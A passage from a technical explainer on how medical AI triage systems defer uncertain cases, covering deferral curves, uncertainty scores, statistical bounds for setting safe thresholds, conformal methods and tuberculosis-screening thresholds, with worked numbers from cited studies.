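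Neither version measures performance at the threshold a department will use. The average gives the same weight to a system that defers 95% of patients as to one that defers 5%, and few departments would consider the first. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues report results on twelve medical imaging datasets. On the intracranial haemorrhage scans, with an ensemble of five networks, their method had a much better AURC than a rival based on training dynamics, but no advantage at the thresholds the study set for the two methods. Its AURC was 0.0043, about a fifth of the rival's 0.0221. At those thresholds, their method was right on 95.37% of the scans it kept and deferred 7.4%, while the rival was right on 95.39% and deferred 6.2%.

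The area under the curve also depends on which error the curve plots, so for a rare disease, an area based on overall error is as misleading as overall accuracy.

### The largest yield within a limit

For a rule-out system, a team usually wants to know how many patients it can clear without exceeding its limit on missed disease. The safe-yield frontier gives the answer for each possible limit. With α for the limit and t for the threshold, it is

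largest yield at α = the maximum of yield(t) over all t for which error(t) ≤ α

The frontier comes from the same sorted cases as the deferral curve, but it can only rise or stay level as the limit loosens. In the ten-case example, the model can defer two, three, or at least eight cases under a 15% limit. The frontier uses the fewest deferrals, which is two, so its value at that limit is 80%.

Papers use different names for the axes. Bernstein and colleagues plot the "gross false omission rate" against the "caseload reduction rate", their term for the yield. Others call the yield the dismissal rate or rule-out coverage. Machine-learning papers usually plot selective risk or accuracy against coverage, and some report the deferral rate as a rejection rate.

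The mammography data give four points on such a frontier.

| Highest score cleared | Yield | False omission rate | Cancers cleared | Share of all 864 cancers | Extra exams cleared per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 0.07% | 17 | 2% | 1,414 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.12% | 49 | 6% | 534 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 0.19% | 123 | 14% | 308 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 0.26% | 223 | 26% | 213 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with clearing nobody. A programme with a limit of 0.15% would fall between the second and third rows. Its cut-off, calculated from the full data, is 0.06, which clears 41% of exams.

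Clearing exams at random would give a false omission rate of 0.76% at every yield, so the model does much better than chance even at 75%. But the false omission rate rises less than fourfold from the first row to the last, while the number of cancers missed rises thirteenfold. Plotting the share of all cancers missed alongside the false omission rate makes it much easier to see how many more are missed over the last few points of yield.

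### How a model gets its confidence score

Everything so far depends on how the score ranks the cases. The most common score is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Another is entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

Both scores have trouble with a model that is confidently wrong, so systems often measure how much several predictions for the same patient disagree. A deep ensemble gets these predictions by training the same kind of network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it runs a single network many times with random parts switched off. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives one patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. For another patient, half the networks give almost 0% and half almost 100%, so the average is again 50%. The entropy of the average is the same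 for both patients. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, is zero for the first patient and high for the second. The first X-ray is probably ambiguous, while the second is one for which the training data did not lead the networks to the same answer.

A trained rejection head learns to predict the model's errors, like the auditor model described earlier. Nguyen Hong and colleagues train theirs, a small network, on an ensemble's right and wrong answers to held-out cases. They report an AURC 68% lower on average than a standard ensemble's. The network receives only two inputs, the highest average probability and the entropy of the average. As the two patients above show, the entropy can't measure disagreement, although it is meant to. When there are only two classes, each input can be calculated from the other, so the network has only ordinary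 confidence to work with. It could then improve the order only by learning that some more confident answers are wrong more often than less confident ones. Large gains on two-class tasks therefore need another explanation, such as how the method weights the ensemble's members.

Recalibrating a model is a much more common repair, but it does little for deferral. A change that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't move the curve, as in the earlier example of the squared scores. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and which can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration but barely moved the deferral curve, while an ensemble of five networks brought the curve closest to the perfect one. Histogram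 binning can even make deferral worse, because it gives many cases the same score, so the choice of which of them to defer is random.

### Why real curves fall short of the perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot divide the distance between a model's curve and the perfect curve into five parts.

| Source of the gap | Example in triage | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | The X-ray fits either diagnosis, or experts disagree on the label | Repeated or cleaner labels, if the labels are the problem |
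| Limits of the model | The network is too simple to use what the image contains | A larger model, or training from a stronger one |
| Ranking error | The score defers right answers ahead of wrong ones | Ensembles, or scores that use more information about the case |
| Sampling noise | There are too few test cases to place the curve accurately | More labelled cases |
| Training flaws and changed conditions | Training stopped short of the best fit, or the hospital has a different scanner | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

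Ranking error is the expected accuracy lost when the confidence score doesn't select the best cases. At coverage c, it is the average chance of a right answer in the best possible selection minus the average chance in the score's selection. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The gap is at most the sum of the five parts, and a single change, such as a larger model, can reduce several of them at once. The analysis also counts every error equally, so for a rule-out system the table is a useful list of things to check but doesn't show how much each one contributes to missed disease.

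### Emergency triage

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, and the dangerous mistake is under-triage, giving a patient too low a level. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts one of five levels from vital signs, other intake data and the patient's main complaint. Its confidence score is a trained combination of seven inputs, including how complete the vital signs are, how reliable the complaint text seems, whether the intake data and the text point to the same level, and how far the likeliest level is ahead of the runner-up. The training penalises each level of under-triage three times as heavily as each level of over-triage.

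The main test used part of a dataset of 418,100 emergency visits. Without deferral, the model under-triaged 9.6% of patients. At 80% coverage, the rate among the patients it still triaged was 4.7% with the trained score and 5.1% with a rule that defers the patients with the highest expected penalty. Both methods used the same predictions, so the difference is due only to the order in which they defer patients.

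The reduction from 9.6% is much larger than the difference between the two scores. If the rates are shares of all the patients the model does not defer, then of every 1,000 patients, the model would under-triage 96 without deferral and about 38 with it. The deferred fifth therefore contains about 60% of the patients who would have been under-triaged, or about 57% with the simpler rule, compared with 20% under random deferral. The gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two scores is also about as large as the variation between training runs that Qiang and colleagues report for some of the other scores.

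The trained score has a clearer advantage on the average penalty, which also counts over-triage and how many levels off each answer is. The trained score averaged 0.208, compared with 0.239 for the simpler rule and 0.315 for the highest class probability. When the team replaced the penalty in the deferral part of the training with an ordinary classification loss, the average penalty rose to 0.258, although overall performance without deferral barely changed. Training a score on the penalty can therefore make it defer better than training it on classification errors in general. All of these results measure agreement with the recorded triage level, not patient outcomes.

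### Intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its models predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has, using health records, chest X-rays or both, and defer the predictions with the highest entropy. The best standard model used both sources and had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.739 with no deferral. The average over the whole range of deferral was lower, at 0.705, although deferral should have raised it.

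A fall in the area under the ROC curve doesn't necessarily mean more missed disease. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and one patient scores 0.4. That patient is four times as likely as average to have the condition, but the score is close to 0.5, so the entropy is high and the system defers the case. The remaining patients with the condition mostly have low scores, which are hard to tell apart from those of healthy patients, so the area under the curve falls. This is a failure if the model is supposed to find the condition among the patients it keeps. In a rule-out system, deferring the patient at 0.4 is the right decision, and the team should count how many of the cleared patients have the condition.

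Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to poor calibration in the rarer class. The same model's calibration error was only about 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition. Part of that gap comes from how they calculate calibration error. A model that gave every patient a 10% chance of a condition affecting 10% of them would be perfectly calibrated. Yet among the patients who had the condition, it would be 90% confident in the wrong answer, and its calibration error would be 90 points. The 49 points therefore don't prove that the probabilities are wrong, but they do show that a model with a low overall calibration error can still be confidently wrong about most of the patients who have a rare condition.

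The results of the attempted repairs are consistent with the argument about ordering. Temperature scaling left the average under deferral at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.9 points. This is probably because the extra weight raises the scores of patients who may have a rare condition. That hardly changes the order of the disease scores, but it changes which scores are near 0.5 and therefore which patients the system defers. The gains varied a lot between conditions, and few were statistically significant individually.

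### Deferral aimed at the dangerous classes

Entropy and mutual information treat doubt between two harmless diagnoses the same as doubt between a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared ten deferral scores on photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic eye disease. The model assigns one of four grades, and the two most severe need treatment. For each photograph it makes 30 slightly different predictions. The new scores measure how much these predictions vary for each grade k:

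C_k = variance of p_k / (2 × mean of p_k)

Dividing by the mean matters because a probability that stays near zero can't vary much. The most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, so its raw variance is small even when the predictions disagree strongly about it. The grades' C_k values add up to approximately the mutual information, so each is roughly that grade's share of the model's uncertainty. The best of the new scores uses the larger of the two C_k values for the severe grades.

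| Deferral score | Area under the curve of severe cases missed | Severe cases missed at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.639 | 43.9% |
| Raw variance, severe grades | 0.650 | 40.9% |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Larger C_k of the severe grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |

The last column is the percentage of the model's kept severe cases that it graded as not needing treatment. Compared with mutual information, the new score reduces the area by 35% but reduces misses at 80% coverage by only 11%, so most of its advantage comes at lower coverage, where the model defers many more patients. No score in the table makes the model fit to work alone on 80% of patients, because even with the best one, it misses three in ten of the severe cases it keeps.

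The ranking also depends on how the model produces its repeated predictions. When Toure and Stephens switched to Monte Carlo dropout, the area for the score that had been best rose to 0.419, almost the same as for mutual information. A different score, which responds when probability shifts between a safe grade and a severe one across the repeated predictions, came first with an area of 0.197. It also came first with an ensemble of five networks. A hospital can't choose a deferral score from a published ranking unless its model estimates uncertainty in the same way, and it should compare a few scores on its own model.

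### How a good curve can mislead

A curve can improve just because the system defers one kind of patient. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of 800 younger patients and 20% of 200 older ones, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. If it defers all the older patients, the error rate falls to 2% at 80% coverage. Yet the confidence score may not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, and a rule based on age would have done just as well. At a hospital with twice as many older patients, the same threshold would also defer twice as many cases.

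The liver-tumour models missed small tumours in about two out of three cases but outlined large ones reliably, because the training scans contained almost no small tumours. Kutlu and colleagues therefore recorded the tumour sizes among deferred and retained scans at 70% and 50% coverage. A triage team can do the same with age, sex, scanner and severity at the threshold it plans to use, and draw a separate curve for each group that is large enough.

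The strict end of the curve, where most rule-out systems would operate, is usually estimated from very few cases. In the mammography data, the false omission rate of 0.03% at scores up to 0.02 comes from only 3 cancers, so even with a sample of 114,229 exams, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.005% to 0.08%. A hospital that tested the same model on 5,000 exams would expect about two cancers among the 36% of exams that score 0.05 or below. It would have roughly a 12% chance of finding none, and its curve would then show all of those exams cleared with no missed cancers.

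Results also look too good when a team chooses a threshold and measures its performance on the same cases. If the hospital's 5,000 exams include 38 cancers and it sets the threshold just below the lowest cancer score, the sensitivity in that sample is 100% by construction. But a future cancer from the same population has a 1 in 39 chance of scoring lower than all 38, so the expected sensitivity is about 97.4%. Building the frontier makes this problem worse, because the team picks the highest-yield threshold that meets each limit, and that threshold may meet the limit only because a few cases happened to fall on the right side of it.

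Bernstein and colleagues chose their two main cut-offs from the same exams they used to report the results. The bias at those cut-offs is probably small, since 49 and 223 cancers fall below them, but it would matter more at a cut-off of 0.02. Choosing the best of several models or confidence scores on the test set used to report results creates the same bias, even if a team never adjusts a threshold. A team needs to make all these choices on one group of patients and then measure the result on a separate group.

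## Fixing the threshold so that the error limit holds

Even on a separate group of patients, the observed error rate can fall below the limit by luck. Suppose the limit on the false omission rate is 0.1% and a model's true rate is 0.2%. If the model clears 1,000 test patients, it has about a 14% chance of showing no missed cases. If a team used those patients to pick the best of ten such models with unrelated errors, the chance that its pick showed no missed cases would be about 77%. To claim that the limit holds, the team needs to show that an upper confidence bound on the true rate, and not only the observed rate, is below the limit.

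### An upper bound on misses

Suppose a fixed threshold clears n test patients, and k of them turn out to have the disease. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the rate U at which k or fewer misses would have only a small chance δ of occurring:

Σ C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

If the true rate were higher than U, a result this good would be even less likely. If a team calculates U this way with δ at 5%, the true rate will be above U in at most 5% of samples. Statistical software gives U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

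With no misses, the formula reduces to U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. No misses among 500 cleared patients is compatible with a false omission rate as high as about 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cleared patients with no misses. The same formula works for sensitivity if n is the number of patients with the disease. If true sensitivity were 98%, the chance of catching all 149 diseased patients would be 0.98^149, just under 5%, so 149 is the smallest number that can show a sensitivity above 98%.

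| Misses found | Cleared patients needed to show false omission below 0.1% | Diseased patients needed to show sensitivity above 98% | People screened to find that many, at 0.76% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 149 | about 19,600 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 236 | about 31,100 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 313 | about 41,200 |

The last column uses the prevalence in the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied. A hospital can collect 149 typical cancers from several years of records instead of screening 19,600 people. This doesn't work for the false omission rate, because that rate depends on prevalence.

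These are minimum sizes, and a good threshold will often fail a test that small. If the actual false omission rate is 0.03%, less than a third of the limit, the chance of passing a test that allows no misses among 3,000 cleared patients is only about 41%. With 6,290 cleared patients and up to two misses allowed, the chance rises to about 71%.

The bound also assumes that the observations are independent. A mammography exam contains several images of the same woman, and counting them separately would make the sample look larger than it is. Shafie and colleagues therefore give each exam the highest score among its images and count it once.

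### Searching without spoiling the guarantee

The exact bound applies to one threshold fixed in advance. If a team calculates it for 100 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes, it has given luck 100 chances. The following procedure allows a search and keeps the guarantee:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, write down the error limit and the acceptable chance δ of a false assurance.
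2. Freeze the model, and split the labelled patients at random into a search set and a test set, with all of one patient's exams in the same set.
3. On the search set, draw the safe-yield frontier and choose a few candidate thresholds. Put them in order, usually from the strictest to the loosest.
4. On the test set, calculate the bound for the first candidate. If it is within the limit, move to the next, and stop at the first failure.
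5. Use the last candidate that passed. If the first one failed, clear nobody until there are more labelled cases.

Step 4 is fixed-order testing, which needs no correction for the number of candidates. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The first threshold tested has to clear enough patients for a pass to be possible. The strictest threshold might clear only 200 patients, and its bound would then be at least 1.5% even with no misses, so a search that started there would fail immediately.

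A team that doesn't want to commit to a testing order can divide δ by the number of candidate thresholds (the Bonferroni correction). With four candidates, each one has to pass at 98.75% confidence instead of 95%. The simplest alternative is to choose a single threshold on the search set and test only that one.

The mammography counts show the downside of the guarantee. Suppose these exams are the test set and the limit is a false omission rate of 0.1%.

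| Highest score cleared | Yield | Cancers among cleared exams | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 of 11,287 | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 of 24,046 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 0.04 | 29% | 31 of 33,566 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 of 41,127 | 0.12% | 0.15% |

If the team went by the observed rate, it would choose a threshold of 0.04 and clear 29% of exams. Fixed-order testing accepts 0.02 but stops at 0.03, which fails, so the team can justify clearing only 10%. With twice as many exams and the same cancer rates, 0.03 would pass too. A Bonferroni correction for four candidates still accepts 0.02, with a bound of 0.09%. Correcting for 100 candidates raises that bound to about 0.12%, and then no threshold passes, so it helps to keep the list of candidates short.

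If the test fails, the team can't adjust the model and try again on the same test set, because each retry makes it more likely that the model will pass by chance. Any other step that uses local outcomes also needs its own group of patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate groups: one to adjust the model's scores to the local prevalence, one to set the thresholds, and one to count the diseased patients whom the system releases without review.

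Citation screening has the same gap between the yield in hindsight and the yield a team can defend. Reviewers use software that ranks records by likely relevance, and they would like to stop before the end of the list. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, simulated this on 16 fully screened sets of records. Stopping exactly when reviewers had found 95% of the relevant records would have saved about 65% of the reading by their headline figure, or 50% by their standard measure averaged over all 16 sets. Reviewers in a live project can't identify that point, because they don't know how many relevant records are still unread. A statistical stopping rule that estimates this number from the records already screened saved 20%. Looser settings of the rule saved 27% and 32%, but some runs then stopped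 short of the 95% target.

### Conformal triage

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of search to the three-zone layout. The model scores head CT scans for serious abnormalities such as bleeding or tumours. The hospital sets a minimum positive predictive value for the high-risk group and a minimum negative predictive value for the low-risk group.

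The method then finds each cut-off on a labelled calibration set from the hospital. It starts at the extreme end of the scale and moves inwards as long as the binomial upper bound on the group's error rate stays within the limit. Using δ/2 for each cut-off ensures that both guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ. The method doesn't depend on how the model works or require retraining it.

The paper's stated guarantee is about predictive values, but its formal goal limits different quantities, the share of healthy patients called high-risk and the share of diseased patients called low-risk. The printed formula for the bound on a group's error rate also uses the size of the whole calibration set, but the bound is valid only with the number of patients in that group.

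Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the method cut false positives from 233 to 8 while abstaining on 14% of scans. False positives fell from 45% to 5% of the scans flagged as high-risk, so the high-risk group shrank from about 520 scans to about 160. The number of real abnormalities in that group also fell, from about 285 to about 150. Much of the improvement therefore came from moving patients, including many with real abnormalities, out of the high-risk group.

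The team tested the guarantees on two datasets from Massachusetts General Hospital. The larger has 9,122 scans, with labels that software extracted from the radiology reports and a neuroradiologist then checked. The team used 3,000 of these scans to fit the method. The smaller has 827 scans, each labelled by a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience. The table gives the negative predictive value at a 95% target for three ways of combining a scan's slice scores into a single score.

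| Method for combining slices | Rest of the larger set | Carefully labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Simple threshold | 96.3% | 94.2% |

According to the text, the method achieved its guarantee at every setting, but five of these six figures are below the target. On the larger set, the shortfall with logistic regression could be due to chance, but with about 6,000 test scans, the shortfall with isotonic regression is harder to attribute to chance. Isotonic regression is flexible enough to overfit, and the paper doesn't mention using separate scans to fit it and to choose the cut-offs. If the same 3,000 scans were used for both, some shortfall would be expected.

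The larger failure is on the carefully labelled scans, where up to 12.7% of the low-risk group had an abnormality, above the 5% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the reports used as calibration labels, which had missed some abnormalities. The low-risk group therefore appeared to have fewer abnormalities than it did. More scans with the same kind of label would only have produced a tighter bound around the wrong rate.

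### Guarantees on prediction sets

Most conformal methods give each patient a prediction set, a list of the diagnoses the model can't exclude, and guarantee that the list contains the true one for at least a fraction 1 − α of patients. They don't bound the error rate in a chosen group. Li and colleagues examine a triage system that acts on these sets. It releases a patient when "no event" is the only entry, flags a patient when "event" is the only entry, and defers when the set contains both or neither.

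To build the sets, the team usually scores each possible label as 1 minus the model's probability for it. It then sorts the scores of the true labels for n calibration patients from lowest to highest, and the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new patient's set contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee covers all patients together, and most patients are healthy. If a share π of patients have the event, the sets could fail only on them and still meet the overall target, so the guaranteed coverage among patients with the event is only

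1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative

Of the lung-cancer patients Li and colleagues studied, 22.8% had the event. With α at 10%, the guarantee can hold even if the sets leave out the event for up to 44% of the patients who had it. In the mammography data, where the prevalence of cancer was 0.76%, a 90% guarantee could hold even if every woman with cancer were released.

Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but the required position in the sorted list exists only if there are at least 1/α − 1 diseased patients, which is 9 for a 10% miss rate and 49 for 2%. With fewer, "event" stays in every set and the system cannot release anyone. Li and colleagues found that separate calibration sent nearly all their patients back to human review because the local sample had too few events. After they corrected for prevalence, the pooled version sent fewer patients to review, but it released more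 patients, some of whom went on to have the event.

The conformal guarantee needs only 49 diseased patients, where the exact bound needed 149, because it limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 49 diseased patients and the threshold just below the lowest of their scores, the miss rate averages 2%, but it exceeds 2% for 37% of such calibration sets. With 149 patients, that share falls to 5%. A hospital sets its threshold once, from a single calibration set, so 149 is the safer number to plan for.

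### Limiting wrong decisions among the patients acted on

*Act or Defer* (Zitnik Lab, 2026) describes StratCP, which limits errors among the patients for whom the system makes a decision. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of those decisions that are wrong. When the decision is to clear a patient, this is the expected false omission rate.

For each new patient, the method calculates a conformal p-value, which is small when few calibration patients with a score that high would have been decided wrongly. It then uses the p-values of all the waiting patients to calculate how many it can act on. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, the budget is 5%, and 20 of them have p-values of 1% or less. About 1 in 100 wrong decisions would get a p-value that small, so at most about 1 of the 20 should be wrong. That is 5%, so the standard version of this step acts on those 20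 and defers the rest.

StratCP gives each deferred patient a prediction set, which is a list of possible diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cut-off calibrated on everyone would not give them the promised coverage. StratCP therefore recalibrates using only the calibration patients whom the same rule would have deferred. The clinician can then expect the list to include the true diagnosis in, say, 95% of deferred cases. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to keep related diagnoses together on the list, such as neighbouring grades of diabetic eye disease.

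With a 5% error limit and 39 possible eye conditions, StratCP acted on an average of 119.2 patients and was wrong on 4.8% of them. Standard conformal prediction acted on 97.5 and was wrong on 4.0%. StratCP therefore acted on about 22 more patients and made about two more wrong decisions. Its advantage is clearer for IDH mutations in brain tumours, where 4.6% of its positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method.

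The false discovery rate is also an average, so a group of patients can have more errors than the budget allows. A batch rule suits a screening programme, which can process a day's exams together, better than an emergency department, where patients arrive one at a time, because the decision for each patient depends partly on the scores of the others in the batch. A 5% budget would also be far too loose for screening mammograms, because clearing every patient would meet it.

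### TRUST

Shafie and colleagues use the exact bound to train and test their mammography model, TRUST. At the start of each pass through the training data, the method finds the highest threshold at which the 95% upper bound on the share of cancer images among the cleared images is at most 1%. It then penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below that threshold or within a small margin above it, to push cancer scores out of the range in which the system clears exams.

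After training, the team chose a threshold on 20% of the Newfoundland and Labrador cases and tested it on the other 80% (4,797 cases). At the 98% sensitivity target, TRUST cleared 19.74% of the test cases, and the 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among the cleared cases was 0.70%. A version that kept the threshold from training cleared 15.45%, with an upper bound of 0.89%.

A bound of 0.70% is close to the 0.76% cancer rate among all the women in Bernstein and colleagues' screening data, so on its own it would hardly distinguish the cleared women from unselected women. The comparison is a little unfair to TRUST because about 2.5% of its sample had cancer. The published figures imply that the roughly 947 cleared cases included one of the test set's 119 cancers. If the model separated cancers from healthy exams equally well at a prevalence of 0.76%, the 99% bound would be roughly 0.2%. Because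 this much lower figure is an extrapolation, it does not carry the statistical guarantee of the original bound.

The model missed one of 119 cancers, for an observed sensitivity of 99.2%. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 96%, so the test doesn't show that the model meets its 98% target.

The threshold depends on the roughly 30 cancers in the search set. Catching 98% of 30 means catching all of them, so the threshold sits just below the lowest-scoring one. A threshold chosen that way has a true sensitivity below 98% about 55% of the time. A single unusual cancer could also move the threshold enough to change the yield by several points, which makes the 4-point gain over the fixed version hard to rely on. However, a second dataset showed a gain of similar size. Shafie and colleagues list the small number of cancers as a limitation.

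They also reported a clearance rate only if the test set met the sensitivity target, and put "N/A" otherwise. The baseline model has no result at either target on the Newfoundland data, so a reader can't tell whether it missed by one cancer or by ten. The rule also weakens the 99% bound, which has its stated confidence only if the team reports it whatever the test shows. At the 98% target, a result appears only if the system cleared at most two cancers, and with about 947 cleared cases that keeps the bound below 0.9%. If the true cancer rate among cleared cases were 1%, every published bound would be too low.

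The scores also came from five models. Each was trained on a different four-fifths of the cases and scored the remaining fifth, and the team pooled the scores before choosing the threshold. This makes good use of a small dataset, but the certificate applies to the pooled scores, while a clinic would install a single model whose scores might be on a slightly different scale.

The external test avoids that problem. Shafie and colleagues trained a single model on American and Australian mammograms, kept it unchanged, and chose its threshold on the Newfoundland search set. At the 98% target it cleared 12.95% of the test cases with a bound of 1.06%, which implies one missed cancer. At the 95% target it cleared 19.87% with a bound of 1.37%, which implies five. The model ranked exams usefully for patients from a new region, but its yield at the 98% target was a third lower than that of locally trained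 models. Because the team set the threshold on local cases, the test doesn't show whether a threshold can be carried over unchanged.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees are averages over patients. Suppose a system clears 9,000 younger patients, of whom 3 have the disease, and 1,000 older patients, of whom 6 do. The overall false omission rate is 0.09%, within a limit of 0.1%, but the rate among older patients is 0.6%. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) describes Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each category separately so that the error rate holds within it. Each category therefore needs a full sample of its own. Showing that the false omission rate among older patients is below 0.1% would take at least 3,000 cleared older patients, and groups defined by characteristics other than age would each need as many.

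If 100 hospitals each set a threshold this way with a 95% guarantee, up to about five could still have a true error rate over their limit, and their calibration data would not show which ones.

The guarantees also assume exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration patients with future ones would not change their joint distribution. A new scanner, a different referral pattern or a change in how common the disease is can violate this assumption, and the threshold calculation doesn't detect the violation. A larger calibration set doesn't help if its patients don't represent those being triaged, so a new site has to set or check the threshold on its own cases.

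It can be hard to tell afterwards which assumption failed. Before conformal triage, a neuroradiologist at Massachusetts General had written a rule by hand for the same model. The rule flagged a scan if at least three slices scored 0.9 or more, cleared it if no more than one slice scored above 0.6, and abstained otherwise. Its positive predictive value was 92% on the carefully labelled scans and 70% on the larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in the patients. But they also say that the labels in the larger set missed some abnormalities, and a correct flag on one of those scans would be counted as a false alarm. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labels, and only a second, careful reading of the flagged scans in the larger set could show how much.

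## Checking the threshold against local patients

A threshold can meet an error limit in a sound evaluation at one hospital and exceed the same limit at the next. Suppose two hospitals rule out disease using a test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50%. At the first, 0.76% of patients have the disease, which is the cancer rate in the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied. At the second, 62.8% do, which is the share of abnormal films among the 1,961 Danish hospital X-rays described earlier.

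| Per 100,000 patients | Prevalence 0.76% | Prevalence 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 760 | 62,800 |
| Of those, ruled out | 15 | 1,256 |
| Healthy patients ruled out | 49,620 | 18,600 |
| Yield | 50% | 20% |
| False omission rate | 0.03% | 6.3% |

The second site clears fewer than half as many patients, and each cleared patient is about 200 times as likely to be ill. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

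odds of disease if ruled out = odds of disease before the test × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The last factor is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04, at both sites, so a low score divides a patient's odds of disease by 25 at either one. But patients at the second site start with odds 220 times as high as those at the first.

### When sensitivity and specificity move too

A hospital cannot work out how a borrowed threshold will perform from its own prevalence and the published sensitivity and specificity, because those two figures are averages over the patients in the study and can change with the mix of patients. Suppose some software catches 99% of advanced cases of a disease and 80% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 97% in a hospital where 90% of cases are advanced, but 86% in a community screening programme where only 30% are, so the share of diseased patients it misses rises from 3% to 14%.

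Tuberculosis screening is a good case for studying the problem because programmes in many countries use the same few commercial products. The software scores each chest X-ray, and people who score at or above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews how performance at a fixed threshold differs between groups. Sensitivity was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for patients with too few bacteria in their sputum to show under a microscope. For two of three products, it was about 13 points lower in people with HIV, whose X-rays can look less typical.

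Old tuberculosis scars cause the opposite error, false positives. At a score of 0.5, one product had a specificity of 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in people who had. Among hospital inpatients in Lima, the same product detected about 91% of cases, but its specificity was only 32% to 44%.

A change of equipment can also affect a model's performance. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, trained a skin-lesion model mainly on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and then tested it on smartphone photographs. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, fell from 74% to 55% on average across the four classes. Calibration also worsened, and the model could decide fewer cases on its own. The area under the ROC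 curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, held up comparatively well. A model can still rank patients fairly well at a new site when its old threshold is no longer appropriate, so a good area under the curve from another hospital is weak evidence that the threshold will suit local patients.

### A borrowed threshold in South Africa

*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes screening people aged 15 and over from mobile vans in rural KwaZulu-Natal. The team took its first threshold from earlier studies, which suggested that a score of 60 out of 100 would catch more than 80% of tuberculosis, and used it for a pilot phase of 1,090 people. A radiologist who couldn't see the scores later read every X-ray and judged 198 abnormal, of which the software had flagged 54. The team had sent home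 131 people who should have given sputum, and it could not reach 22 of them again.

After the pilot, the team lowered the threshold to 25. At that score the software flagged 85% of the X-rays the radiologist called abnormal and 34% of those called normal.

Most of the 198 people with abnormal X-rays probably didn't have tuberculosis, so the pilot figure exaggerates how badly the old threshold did at detecting the disease. It still did worse than expected from the literature. Laboratory tests confirmed 99 cases among the 9,914 people in the whole survey. Of these, 33 scored below 60, so the old threshold would have caught about two-thirds of the confirmed cases. About 80% of the 99 people had no symptoms. Fehr and colleagues suggest that community screening finds tuberculosis earlier, when X-ray signs are subtler, than the clinics where most earlier studies took place.

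With the lower threshold, the team also found 15 symptom-free people with tuberculosis whose X-rays the radiologist had judged normal. But they had to request sputum from about 60% of participants, compared with only 20% if they had relied on the radiologist's readings.

Fehr and colleagues later scored the same X-rays with the next version of the software, and the score that matched the radiologist's sensitivity rose from about 39 to about 47. Results vary far more between products. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% up to 89%. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the product and version it was set for.

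### What the World Health Organization advises

The World Health Organization (WHO) allows screening programmes to use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2021) made this a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it. Neither document sets a threshold. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, the guidance is that a programme should decide what sensitivity it needs and then use local data to find the score that achieves it.

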